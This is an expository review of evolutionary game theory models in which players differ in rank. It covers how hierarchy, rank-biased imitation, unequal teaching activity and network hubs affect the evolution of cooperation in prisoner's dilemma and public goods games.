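# Social hierarchy and the evolution of cooperation in evolutionary games

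## Cooperation games, selection and the meaning of rank

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how behaviors, called strategies, become more or less common in a population depending on how much they benefit those who use them. John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field in 1973 with work on animal contests, and much of it now deals with cooperation. In this literature, cooperating means giving up something of one's own to produce a benefit that others receive or share. Defecting, or free riding, means giving up nothing and taking whatever others produce. A free rider among cooperators does better than they do, so one would expect selection to eliminate cooperation. Yet *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) lists examples of cooperation such as vampire bats giving blood meals to roost mates and people limiting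 their catch in common fishing grounds.

Most models of how cooperation evolves treat the players as interchangeable, though members of real groups, from hyena clans to companies, seldom are. Models of social hierarchy rank the players, give those higher up an advantage, and compare the outcome with an egalitarian baseline, which is the same model without rank differences. They use the same few games and rules for how strategies spread as the rest of the field.

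### Four games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) describe the game with four payoffs in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*. Two cooperators each get the reward R, and two defectors each get the punishment P. When one cooperates and the other defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Each player then gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

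The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma that is easier to interpret. A cooperator loses c and the partner gains b, which is larger than c. In Iyer and Killingback's example, two people each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. If b is 3 and c is 1, two donors gain 2 each, while a donor who meets a non-donor loses 1 and the non-donor gains 3.

The snowdrift game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that cooperators benefit from their own work. Two people are stuck in a car behind a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the road costs c, which they split if both shovel. If one refuses to shovel, the other should still dig, because b − c is better than a night in the car. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never the best reply to a defector.

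| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates, partner defects | Player defects, partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | R | S | T | P |
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 |
| Simplified dilemma for simulations | 1 | 0 | T | 0 |

The last row is convenient because it leaves only T to vary, at values a little above 1. It is strictly a borderline case, because a player who faces a defector earns nothing whether they cooperate or defect. But Szabó and Fáth report in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that in spatial simulations it behaves much like the proper dilemma with S just below zero.

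The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of G players puts either 1 or nothing into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r, greater than 1, and every member then gets an equal share, free riders included. For a player with N_C cooperators among the other members, the payoffs are:

cooperator: r(N_C + 1)/G − 1

defector: rN_C/G

Contributing one unit changes a player's own payoff by r/G − 1, so she loses by contributing as long as r is smaller than G. In a group of five with r = 3, a contributor gets back 0.6 of the unit she put in, and the other four share 2.4. Each player ends up with 2 if all five contribute and with nothing if nobody does.

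### How strategies spread

A game only fixes the payoffs. To get evolution one also needs a rule that turns payoffs into change, and the most studied is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. A strategy's share of the population grows, per head, at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. If x is the fraction of cooperators, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, this comes to:

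rate of change of x = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when everybody plays the same strategy. Otherwise, the direction of change depends only on which strategy has the higher payoff. Szabó and Fáth derive the equation both from reproduction, where payoff is the number of offspring, and from learning, where players copy a stranger with a higher payoff at a rate proportional to the difference in payoffs.

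Szabó and Fáth also list the equation's assumptions. The population is very large and well-mixed, so any two members are equally likely to meet. All players have the same payoff table and revise their strategies in the same way. Together, these assumptions treat all players alike, so a model of rank has to break at least one of them.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. This requires that no newcomer earn more against the common strategy than the common strategy earns against itself. If a newcomer earns the same, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind.

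Simulations follow individual players, so they need a rule for each act of copying. The usual choice is the Fermi rule. A player picks a random neighbour as a role model, compares payoffs, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability:

W = 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − role model's payoff)/K])

The probability W that a player copies a role model depends on the difference between their payoffs and on the amount of noise, K, but not on who the role model is. When the two payoffs are equal, W is 1/2. With K near zero, players nearly always copy a role model with a higher payoff and almost never copy one with a lower payoff. With a very large K, W is close to 1/2 whichever of them has the higher payoff. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set K at 0.1 in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*. At that value, a player copies someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher with probability 0.73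 and someone whose payoff is 0.1 lower with probability 0.27.

Chance has a large effect in a small population, and the Moran process is the standard way to include it. At each step, one individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population stays at N. Eventually everyone has the same strategy. If strategies made no difference to fitness, a single mutant's descendants would take over with probability 1/N, since each of the N individuals would have the same chance. Theorists therefore say that selection favours a mutant strategy when its chance of taking over is greater than 1/N. A strategy can meet this criterion and still usually die out, as one with a 2% chance of taking over would in a population of 100.

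Exact results for the Moran process often assume weak selection, where the game contributes only a small part of fitness. Fitness is then 1 − ε + ε × payoff, with ε close to zero. At ε = 0.01, players with payoffs of 3 and 2 have fitness 1.02 and 1.01, so they reproduce at nearly the same rate. A large K in the Fermi rule has a similar effect. Szabó and Fáth consider the assumption adequate for biological systems in which a change of strategy matters little to overall fitness. It also makes the algebra far easier, which probably explains some of its popularity. However, a result that holds under weak selection may fail when payoffs strongly affect fitness.

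### Cooperation among equals

In a well-mixed population that plays the donation game once, cooperators die out. Everyone receives an average benefit of bx, but only cooperators lose c. The difference f_C − f_D is therefore −c for every x, so any mixed population moves towards all defectors. The average payoff is (b − c)x, which falls to zero as cooperators disappear. The public goods game also ends with all defectors when r is below G, but with all cooperators when r is above G.

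In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors coexist at equilibrium. Iyer and Killingback solve the replicator equation and find that the fraction of cooperators settles at (1 − c/b)/(1 − c/(2b)), which is 80% when the benefit b is 3 and the cost c is 1. The average payoff there is 2.4, compared with 2.5 in a population of only cooperators. The dilemma remains but is much milder, so a snowdrift model with ranked players has to exceed an already high baseline of cooperation to show that rank promotes it.

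Cooperators do better when players tend to meet their own type, which biologists call assortment. Suppose that a player meets its own type with probability q and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator then receives b[q + (1 − q)x] − c, while a defector receives b(1 − q)x. The difference is qb − c, so cooperators spread whenever q is greater than c/b. Kinship is the textbook source of assortment, since relatives tend to carry the same strategy, but the algebra applies to any process that brings cooperators together.

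Fixed positions are enough to make cooperators cluster. On a square lattice, each player plays with its four nearest neighbours and copies only them, so copies of a strategy end up next to one another. In the simplified dilemma with T = 1.05, a cooperator on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector across the border has one and earns 1.05, so the border tends to move into the defectors' territory. A lone defector inside a cluster earns 4.2 while the cooperators around it earn 3, so they start to copy it. The defectors then become neighbours and lower one another's payoffs.

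Spatial structure helps cooperators less than pictures of growing clusters might suggest. Szabó and Fáth report that, at a noise level of K = 0.4, cooperators survive up to T ≈ 1.073, whereas well-mixed theory allows none above T = 1. On the square lattice, even this small margin disappears as K approaches zero or becomes very large. Cooperators can fare worse in the donation game. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with only cooperators and defectors, some cooperators survive when the cost is 1% of the benefit, but none do when it is 10%.

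The update rule matters as much as the lattice. If selection is weak and neighbours compete to fill the site of a player who has died, cooperation can evolve when b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. A square lattice has four neighbours per site, so cooperation could evolve at a cost of 10% of the benefit. We can therefore learn little about rank by comparing a ranked model that uses one update rule with an unranked model that uses another.

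In the public goods game on a lattice with overlapping groups of five, Perc and colleagues report that cooperators survive once r exceeds 3.74, well below the well-mixed threshold of 5, but eliminate the defectors only above 5.49. Between 5 and 5.49, defectors survive on the lattice but would vanish from a well-mixed population. The lattice is still a good egalitarian baseline because everyone has the same number of neighbours, so no one holds a better position. Perc and colleagues regard it as an even field for the competing strategies.

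Repetition helps in another way, because players can make their cooperation depend on what the partner did before. Let w be the continuation probability, the chance that two players meet again after each round, so that on average they play 1/(1 − w) rounds. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's last move. Two such players earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each over the whole encounter. A player who always defects takes b from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and gets nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat can therefore hold out against constant defection if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to:

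w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a chance of meeting again, w, above one third is enough to protect reciprocity, but only if it is already common. If half the population plays tit-for-tat and half always defects, tit-for-tat earns more only when w exceeds 2c/(b + c), or 1/2 with the same numbers. A single reciprocator among defectors does even worse. Szabó and Fáth describe a result by Nowak and colleagues for large populations under the Moran process and weak selection: selection favours tit-for-tat if the share of the population at which its players earn as much as defectors is below one third. For the donation game, this requires w > 3c/(b + 2c), which is 0.6 here.

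People respond to w roughly as the theory predicts. In data that Perc and colleagues plot from a review of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, subjects were more likely to cooperate in the first round the further w was above the half-and-half threshold.

Nearly all of these results are limited in that researchers usually score a model by its share of cooperators, not by how well the population lives. Wang and colleagues study a version of tit-for-tat whose players may give very little to one another. On a lattice this strategy can take over completely, and the population then counts as cooperative while earning next to nothing. Rank could make the share of cooperators an even poorer guide to how well most players live, since those at the top may keep most of what cooperation produces.

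### What rank is

Rank is a player's position in an order that gives some players an advantage over others. *Social hierarchy promotes the cooperation prevalence* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a lattice model in which rank is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for higher ranks. In the model's egalitarian baseline, rank has no effect on copying.

Liang and colleagues distinguish hierarchy from diversity. A population is diverse if its members differ, even if nobody ranks above anyone else, as in a village of bakers and fishers. The distinction is not always sharp, though. In some earlier models, players differ in "teaching" ability, which is how readily they pass on their strategies. Liang and colleagues count this as diversity, but one could easily read it as a ranking.

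Strauss and Shizuka (2022), in *The ecology of wealth inequality in animal societies*, define wealth very broadly. Material wealth includes territory, food stores and the empty shells that hermit crabs live in. Embodied wealth is size, strength or knowledge. Relational wealth consists of social ties, and they include both prestige and dominance in it. When reading models, it is better to distinguish prestige from dominance, and both from material wealth.

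A rich hermit whom nobody copies, obeys or fears would come first in a list of fortunes, but he has no advantage over others in any game because he plays none with them. His fortune could stay the same while his relations with others change. If he hires some villagers and can raise or stop their wages, he has power, which is control over what other people get. If he sends guards to beat those who refuse him, he has dominance, which is rank held by force or the threat of it. If the villagers instead ask his advice and copy how he farms because they admire him, he has prestige, which is rank that others grant freely by copying or deferring to its holder.

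These distinctions matter because some advantages seem to raise cooperation and others to lower it. Strauss and Shizuka find the theoretical and empirical results on inequality and collective action complex and often unpredictable, but they see a rough pattern. Inequality in the resources individuals can invest typically lowers cooperation, while inequality in social influence can raise it by eliminating free riders and making coordination easier. If the pattern holds, it is more useful to ask what rank lets its holder do than whether hierarchy as such is good for cooperation.

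High rank has five main meanings in these models. Others may copy a high-ranked player more readily than her payoff alone would warrant. She may take a larger share of what the group produces or wins. She may control a partner's reward while the partner has little control over hers, as in repeated games between unequals. She may lead, so that others contribute when they see that someone has taken charge. Or she may have the authority to punish those who contribute nothing. In some models these positions are fixed from the start, and in others players compete for them, sometimes with effort they could have put into the common task.

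## Rank as influence over who is copied

Under the Fermi rule, a player deciding whether to copy a neighbour considers only their two payoffs. People rarely copy on payoffs alone. A farmer, for example, may copy the village headman even if someone else had a slightly better harvest. Liang and colleagues add this bias toward rank to the copying rule and leave the rest of the lattice model unchanged, so any change in cooperation must come from rank.

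### A copying rule with rank in it

The players sit on a square lattice and play the simplified prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 1, with their four neighbours. The temptation T lies between 1 and 2. Player i has a payoff Πi, which is her average over the four games, and a rank hi between 0 and 1. She picks a random neighbour j and copies j's strategy with probability:

W = 1/(1 + exp[(Πi − Πj(1 + αΔh))/K]), where Δh = hj − hi

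The rank weight α sets how much rank affects who is copied. At α = 0, the update rule is the ordinary Fermi rule, the egalitarian baseline. At α = 1, a neighbour who ranks 0.5 higher counts as if she earned 50% more than she does, and one who ranks 0.5 lower counts as if she earned 50% less. The noise K is 0.025, equivalent to 0.1 in models that add up the four payoffs instead of averaging them.

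Suppose that T is 1.05 and that a defector and a cooperator are neighbours. Each has two cooperating neighbours, so the defector earns 0.525 and the cooperator 0.5. These are the probabilities of copying:

| | α = 0 | α = 1, cooperator ranks 0.5 higher | α = 1, cooperator ranks 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector copies cooperator | 0.27 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |
| Cooperator copies defector | 0.73 | 0.00007 | 0.99999 |

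A payoff difference of 5% has almost no effect compared with a rank difference of 0.5. The table also shows that rank helps a high-ranked defector about as much as a high-ranked cooperator. The rule therefore has no obvious bias towards cooperation, so it is a little surprising that it increases cooperation.

The defector who copies the cooperator in this example lowers her own payoff from 0.525 to 0.5. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) calls such steps worsening moves. It argues that imitators look at what a strategy earns for somebody else, which in a population of unequal players may be a poor guide to what it would earn for them. On a lattice, though, cooperation can only spread through worsening moves, because a defector with cooperating neighbours always loses by switching to cooperation, at least until her neighbours respond. Rank makes these moves more likely when the cooperator outranks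 the defector.

### More cooperation under all three rank distributions

Liang and colleagues simulated the model with three distributions of rank. In the uniform distribution, all ranks between 0 and 1 are equally common. In the exponential and power-law distributions, most players rank low and a few rank high.

Such a model has two thresholds of T. Cooperators eliminate defectors below the lower one, both survive between the two, and defectors eliminate cooperators above the upper one. Rank raised both thresholds. It increased cooperation under all three distributions, most under the uniform one and least under the power law. Liang and colleagues also found the effect on scale-free networks, where a few players have very many neighbours.

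To see how the change happens, they sorted the players into five classes by rank and tracked each class at cluster boundaries, where cooperators and defectors meet. They conclude that clusters form around high-ranked cooperators. Low-ranked neighbours readily copy them and are then slow to copy low-ranked defectors on the other side of the boundary.

Two earlier papers support this picture, although their models represent influence differently. Szolnoki and Szabó (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found more cooperators among influential players than among the others whenever both strategies survived. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2008), in *Diversity of reproduction rate supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, found that the share of cooperators was higher among influential players than in the whole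 population at every parameter setting where both strategies survived.

### Why high-ranked defectors gain less

High-ranked defectors also attract followers, but they do not become cores, because each neighbour who copies them stops cooperating and so lowers their payoff. For example, again with T = 1.05, a high-ranked defector among four low-ranked cooperators earns 1.05 at first. Her payoff falls to 0.79 with one follower, 0.53 with two, 0.26 with three and zero with four.

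Each neighbour who copies a high-ranked cooperator adds 0.25 to her payoff, up to a maximum of 1. Because rank multiplies payoff in this model, being copied increases her influence, whereas it reduces the defector's.

Perc and Szolnoki (2007), in *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, had already described this feedback in a related model, and Szolnoki and colleagues describe what happens next. An influential defector whose income keeps falling eventually compares itself with an influential cooperator whose income has not fallen. The defector then copies the cooperator, and its followers tend to switch too.

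This last step depends on how influential players are linked to one another. If they have no such links, an influential defector may never meet an influential cooperator to learn from. If they have too many, the feedback breaks down because a high-ranked cooperator is reluctant to copy a high-ranked defector next to her, so she keeps cooperating and the defector keeps earning. Szolnoki and colleagues accordingly find that cooperation does best when influential players are neither too common nor too rare, though it rose somewhat even outside that range.

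Perc and Szolnoki tested the condition directly by keeping the distribution of rank fixed but arranging the players so that neighbours had similar ranks. As the distance over which ranks were alike increased, cooperators died out at lower levels of temptation, and at long distances they did only slightly better than in a population without ranks. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since the population was just as unequal as before and only the inequality between neighbours had gone.

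### How strong the hierarchy should be

Liang and colleagues also study a version with only two ranks, which is simple enough to analyse by hand. If the ranks are 1 and 0, cooperators can take over the whole lattice only if:

α > 4T/3 − 1 and α < 1 − T/3

Both conditions follow from asking which defectors could be impossible to convert. If we ignore noise for now, a player copies a neighbour whenever the neighbour's payoff, adjusted for rank, is higher than her own.

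Before cooperation is complete there must be a last defector, assuming that players change strategy one at a time. All four of her neighbours cooperate, so she earns T. Each neighbour has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3/4. If the last defector has a high rank, she will never copy anyone, because no neighbour's adjusted payoff exceeds 3/4. If she has a low rank, a high-ranked neighbour appears to her to earn (3/4)(1 + α), and she copies that neighbour if:

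(3/4)(1 + α) > T, or α > 4T/3 − 1

So rank has to matter enough for a high-ranked cooperator to convert a low-ranked defector who is doing very well.

The upper limit comes from high-ranked defectors who have only low-ranked neighbours. A large random lattice always contains some players in this position. If half of all players have a high rank, for example, one high-ranked player in 16 has four low-ranked neighbours. Such a defector can learn cooperation only from someone below her. Her readiness to do so is greatest when she has just one cooperating neighbour left and earns T/4, while that neighbour earns 3/4. To her, the neighbour's payoff looks like (3/4)(1 − α), so she switches if:

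(3/4)(1 − α) > T/4, or α < 1 − T/3

If α is larger than this, she looks down on her neighbours too much to learn from them, however badly she is doing.

At T = 1.05, the two conditions allow values of α between 0.4 and 0.65. At T = 1.1, the range is 0.47 to 0.63, and at T = 1.2 both limits are 0.6, so the range closes. A stronger hierarchy is therefore not always better for cooperation. With α at 0.8 and T at 1.05, a high-ranked defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 0.26, but that neighbour appears to earn only 0.15.

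The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for full cooperation. A last defector of low rank may have only low-ranked neighbours, who see her payoff of 1.05 next to their own 0.75 and copy her, so defection starts to spread again. Whether it then dies out depends on chance and on where the high-ranked players are, and finding out takes a simulation. Noise also makes the limits slightly inexact. At K = 0.025, a last defector of high rank with high-ranked neighbours copies one of them with a probability of about 6 in a million, but this will eventually happen in a long simulation.

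### Influence without any change in payoffs

Szolnoki and Szabó made some players more influential than others before Liang and colleagues did. They give each player a teaching activity, which *Coevolutionary games* (2009), a review of such models, also calls influence. The probability that a player copies a neighbour is the ordinary Fermi probability multiplied by the neighbour's teaching activity, which is 1 for influential players and a lower number, w, for the rest. If w is 0.1, an uninfluential player passes on her strategy a tenth as often as an influential player with the same payoff.

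Cooperation peaked when about half the players were influential. When none or all of them were, the outcome was the same as in the ordinary model, though a population without influential players took longer to reach it. The outcome therefore depended on how unequally influence was distributed, not on its average level.

Szolnoki and Szabó also tried other ways of making copying unequal. Cooperation was practically unchanged when they made half the players slow to learn instead of slow to teach, or when they slowed copying in both directions along randomly chosen links. When they arranged influential and uninfluential players in a checkerboard pattern, so that each type had neighbours only of the other type, cooperation increased at low temptation but fell at higher temptation. The large gains occurred only when players differed in how readily they taught and were placed at random.

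These comparisons show that not every irregularity in the copying rule helps cooperators. Szolnoki and Szabó say they could not find a simple explanation for the gains. The explanation that influential defectors lose their income came in later papers.

The effect can be large. Szolnoki and colleagues made small-world graphs by randomly rewiring some links of a square lattice while keeping four neighbours for every player. At a temptation of 1.14, cooperators died out in the ordinary model on the plain lattice, but about 45% of the population cooperated when 60% of players were restricted in their ability to pass on strategies and more than half of the links were rewired. At a temptation of 1.02 on a graph with few rewired links, cooperators took over entirely when an intermediate share of players was restricted severely enough.

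Teaching activity changes how often a player's neighbours copy her but, unlike the rule of Liang and colleagues, not whether they prefer copying her to keeping their own strategy. With very little noise, a player almost never copies someone with a lower payoff, and multiplying that probability by a teaching activity of at most 1 leaves it near zero. This probably explains why Szolnoki and Szabó found that their effect vanishes as the noise approaches zero. In Liang and colleagues' model, a high-ranked player with a lower payoff can appear to have the higher one, so rank can still reverse a payoff comparison when there is hardly any noise.

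In all these models, the modeller decides at the outset who is influential. Szolnoki and Perc (2008) removed that assumption in *Coevolution of teaching activity promotes cooperation*. Each time a neighbour copies a player, that player's teaching activity rises by a fixed amount, whichever strategy was copied. With a suitable increment, large differences in influence arise by themselves and help to maintain cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. The rule resembles prestige-biased copying, where people copy those whom others already copy. It also answers the possible objection that the other models assume the hierarchy whose effects they are used to study.

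### Why one paper favours the power law and another the uniform distribution

Perc and Szolnoki make payoffs depend on rank. Each player draws a random factor ξ before the game starts. When two players meet, both their payoffs are multiplied by 1 + ξ, where ξ is the lower-ranked player's factor. They use the same factor for both players so that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma, and they report that using the higher-ranked player's factor instead makes virtually no difference. Copying follows the ordinary Fermi rule with K = 0.1.

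Perc and Szolnoki tried the same three kinds of distribution as Liang and colleagues did later, but found the opposite order, with cooperators benefiting most from the power law and least from the uniform distribution. Without diversity, the highest T at which cooperators survived was 1.01. The other thresholds are in the last column below. The middle columns are calculated from Perc and Szolnoki's formulas at the greatest diversity the formulas allow. The stake is the number that multiplies the payoffs in a game between two random players, and the relative spread is its standard deviation divided by its average.

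| Distribution | Average stake | Relative spread of stakes | Highest T at which cooperators survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Power law | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

The thresholds rise with the relative spread and as the average stake falls. Inequality must account for most of the gain, but smaller stakes may also help by shrinking payoffs, which makes copying more random at the same K. With an average stake of one third, K = 0.1 acts roughly like K = 0.3, and on a square lattice cooperators do better with moderate noise than with very little. But this effect cannot explain much of the gain, because without ranks cooperators survive only up to about T = 1.073 even at K = 0.4.

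The two papers may agree if inequality between neighbours is what matters. Of Perc and Szolnoki's three distributions, the power law is the most unequal. The factors 1 + ξ have no upper limit under the exponential and power-law distributions. At the greatest diversity, a player in the top 1% has a factor of at least 9 under the power law, while no player's factor exceeds 2 under the uniform distribution.

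In Liang and colleagues' model, all ranks must lie between 0 and 1, so a distribution that places most players near the bottom leaves most neighbours with nearly the same rank. Two random players differ by 0.33 on average if ranks are uniform, but by only 0.1 if ranks follow, for example, an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, which keeps nearly all of them within the range. With α at 1, rank would change a typical neighbour's apparent payoff by a third in the uniform population and by a tenth in the exponential one, so the uniform distribution is the most unequal in its effect on copying.

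This reading is an inference, but two of Perc and Szolnoki's results support it. Within each of their distributions, cooperation increased as they widened the differences between players, and it declined when they gave neighbours similar ranks. Other differences between the models could contribute. For example, rank affects the payoffs of both players in Perc and Szolnoki's games, whereas in Liang and colleagues' model it affects only how a player perceives the payoff of a role model she might copy.

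A direct test would be to compare bounded distributions with equal average differences between neighbours and see whether the order disappears. Removing the limit on rank in Liang and colleagues' model would not work. With α at 1, a neighbour ranked 2 below a player would have her payoff multiplied by −1, so the more she earned, the less likely the player would be to copy her.

If the inference is right, we can't learn much from either paper about which shape of hierarchy is best for cooperation in general. A society with a few very influential people and many ordinary ones could help or hinder cooperation, depending on how much more influence the few have and whether ordinary people live next to them.

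### Does the result depend on where payoffs start?

In Liang and colleagues' rule, rank multiplies the role model's payoff, which seems to give cooperators a hidden advantage. A high-ranked defector among defectors earns 0, so a 50% bonus adds nothing, whereas a high-ranked cooperator inside a cluster of cooperators earns 1 and gets the full bonus.

The objection in this form is weaker than it sounds, because a defector who earns 0 has no cooperating neighbours left to convert. The objection matters for a defector with one cooperating neighbour. With T = 1.05 she earns 0.26, and a 50% bonus adds 0.13. The cooperator she faces may earn 0.75, and the same bonus would add 0.375. The multiplication also hurts some cooperators. A high-ranked cooperator whose neighbours all defect earns nothing, so her rank doesn't help her convert the first of them.

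A good way to see how much depends on this is to add the same amount, k, to every payoff. The amount could stand for income that players receive whatever they do. The game remains the same dilemma, and under the ordinary Fermi rule the copying probabilities stay the same too, because k cancels out of the payoff difference. In Liang and colleagues' rule it does not cancel. The difference that decides whether i copies j becomes:

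Πi − Πj(1 + αΔh) − kαΔh

The last term depends on rank alone. If k is large, players copy those above them almost regardless of how well they do.

With α = 1 and k = 1, adding 1 to every payoff can greatly change who is copied. Suppose a low-ranked cooperator earns 0.75 and a neighboring defector earns 0.26 but ranks 0.5 higher. The probability that the cooperator copies the defector is less than one in a million in the original model, but 0.997 after the addition. The added income also helps lone cooperators, since low-ranked defectors will now copy a high-ranked cooperator who had earned nothing. These examples alone don't show whether cooperators or defectors gain more.

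The two-rank conditions allow a more definite answer, at least without noise. With k added to all payoffs, they become:

α > (T − 3/4)/(3/4 + k) and α < (3/4 − T/4)/(3/4 + k)

At T = 1.05, adding 1 to every payoff lowers the permitted range of α from 0.4–0.65 to 0.17–0.28. The range still closes at T = 1.2, whatever the value of k. In this analysis, raising all payoffs equally therefore requires a weaker hierarchy but does not change the highest temptation that allows full cooperation. The qualitative result may well survive, but a particular value of α means little without the baseline payoff. These are inferences from the formula, not published findings, and the conditions are only necessary ones, so simulations with added income could turn out differently.

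The closest published parallel concerns networks on which some players have more neighbours than others. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) shows that if players on such networks add up their payoffs over all neighbours, adding a constant to every payoff changes how strategies spread, because a player with ten neighbours receives the constant ten times and a player with two receives it only twice. On a lattice everyone receives it equally often, so the problem disappears. In Liang and colleagues' model the problem occurs even on a lattice, because rank has the same effect there as the number of neighbours has on an uneven network.

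As a remedy, Luthi and colleagues propose measuring payoffs from the minimum a player can guarantee herself. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 0, so Liang and colleagues already measure payoffs this way, and their choice could be defended as the natural one. The model cannot show whether real people, when choosing whom to imitate, judge others by their total income or by what they gain above some minimum.

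Perc and Szolnoki's results are open to the same objection, because their factors would also multiply the added income. Szolnoki and Szabó's results are not affected, because teaching activity multiplies the probability of copying. That probability depends only on the difference between two payoffs, so a constant added to both cancels out. Since unequal teaching still raises cooperation, the effect of unequal influence cannot come only from multiplying payoffs that start at zero. This is probably the best reason to believe that Liang and colleagues' main result is not just an artifact of their formula.

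### Recent models of unequal influence

In several recent lattice models, players earn influence through their conduct instead of receiving it at random. In the public goods game of *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (2025), players are more likely to choose a neighbour with a high reputation as their role model. When the dilemma is severe, cooperation at first collapses over most of the lattice. The surviving clusters of cooperators then grow and merge until regions of high cooperation, reputation and payoffs dominate.

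*Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026) models players who compare scores that combine payoff and reputation. In one case where cooperation failed, the clusters of cooperators were too small to contain high-earning interior players who could support those at the edge, and defectors broke the clusters up. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' model, in which a strong core is important.

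However, neither model is good evidence that hierarchy in itself promotes cooperation. If players gain reputation by cooperating, a rule that favours players with high reputation directly favours cooperators. Liang and colleagues' result is more surprising because rank in their model does not depend on what a player does.

Hao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary game on mutually influenceing double-layer network*, put influential players, called strength individuals, on a separate lattice above the ordinary players. Ordinary players compare scores, with each player's score a weighted average of her own payoff and that of the strength individual who influences her. With 80% of the weight on the strength individual and a temptation of 1.04, cooperation among ordinary players dropped from 50% to about 30% and then climbed to nearly 100%, while cooperation among strength individuals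 stayed at about 50% throughout. At higher temptations, ordinary players kept cooperating only if the strength individuals had strong influence.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to rank, because the strength individuals learn by reinforcement rather than imitation. They become more likely to repeat an action if its payoff was higher than they expected. This keeps some of them cooperating even when the temptation to defect is high, which gives ordinary players cooperative examples that an ordinary lattice would lack. A version in which both layers learned by imitation would separate the effect of rank from that of reinforcement learning.

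Players can also differ in how they learn. In *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, Xiaochen Wang (2026) varies how many neighbours players consult before updating their strategies and how much weight they give to their own experience compared with their neighbours'. Under weak selection, differences between players in either respect had little or no effect on cooperation when everyone had the same number of neighbours. Szolnoki and Szabó had found much the same for slow learners almost two decades earlier, with a different rule and stronger selection. On a regular lattice, then, cooperators seem to benefit from inequality in how readily players are copied rather than in how they learn. On networks where some players had many more neighbours than others, Wang found that cooperation rose if the best-connected players consulted more neighbours and relied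 more on their own experience.

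## High-ranked individuals with many followers

On a square lattice, even the highest-ranked player has only four neighbours who can copy her, but high-ranked people often have many more followers. A player's degree is her number of neighbours, and a hub is a player with a far higher degree than most. In a scale-free network, the share of players with a given degree falls as a power of that degree, so most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many.

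Liang and colleagues ran their model on scale-free networks of about a million players with an average of four neighbours each, as on the lattice. The number of neighbours follows a power law with exponent −3, so players with 20 neighbours are about eight times as common as players with 40. Half of the players have only two neighbours, and a handful have more than a thousand.

### Rank and audience size

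Liang and colleagues set the rank weight α to 1 and assigned ranks in three ways: at random, by degree so that hubs ranked highest, and in reverse order so that hubs ranked lowest. Compared with the same network without ranks, cooperation rose most when hubs ranked highest, rose less when ranks were random, and fell when hubs ranked lowest. Hierarchy can therefore harm cooperation if the highest-ranked individuals have the fewest followers.

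These results depend on how players measure success. In the main simulations, they compare average payoffs per neighbour, which removes most of a hub's advantage. Suppose T is 1.25 and a cooperating hub has 100 neighbours, 60 of whom cooperate. She earns 60 in total, or 0.6 per game. One of her neighbours is a defector whose only other neighbour also defects, so he earns 1.25 in total, or 0.625 per game. He would almost certainly copy her if players compared totals, but does so with a probability of only 0.27 when they compare averages.

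Rank can restore the hub's appeal to the defector or remove it. When rank follows degree, players with two neighbours fill the bottom half of the ranking, so a hub at the top outranks them by 0.75 on average. She then appears to the defector to earn 1.05, and he copies her. When the ranking is reversed, she appears to earn 0.15, and he almost never copies her.

Without ranks, hubs tend to defect and split cooperators into small groups. In the simulations, when hubs ranked highest, they were likely to cooperate at T = 1.25 and 1.30, and they joined the cooperators around them into one large cluster. At T = 1.35, even high-ranked hubs tended to defect.

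Liang and colleagues also tried total payoffs. Giving hubs the highest ranks still helped cooperation, though less, because cooperation was already common. Giving them the lowest ranks still hurt it. Random ranks made no obvious difference, as one would expect when hubs earn so much more than everyone else. Rank multiplies a role model's payoff by a number between 0 and 2, so it rarely changes which payoff is larger when one is 60 and the other is 1.25. Even a hub with the lowest rank would appear to earn about 15.

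### Do hubs help without rank?

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that cooperation increased in every dilemma they studied as the number of connections per individual became more unequal. Santos and Pacheco had found a similar result for scale-free networks in 2005, using total payoffs. According to Liang and colleagues, hubs, the individuals with many connections, become role models in such simulations because their payoffs are so high, and they end up cooperating because defection undermines a hub's payoff, as it does for high-ranked players on the lattice.

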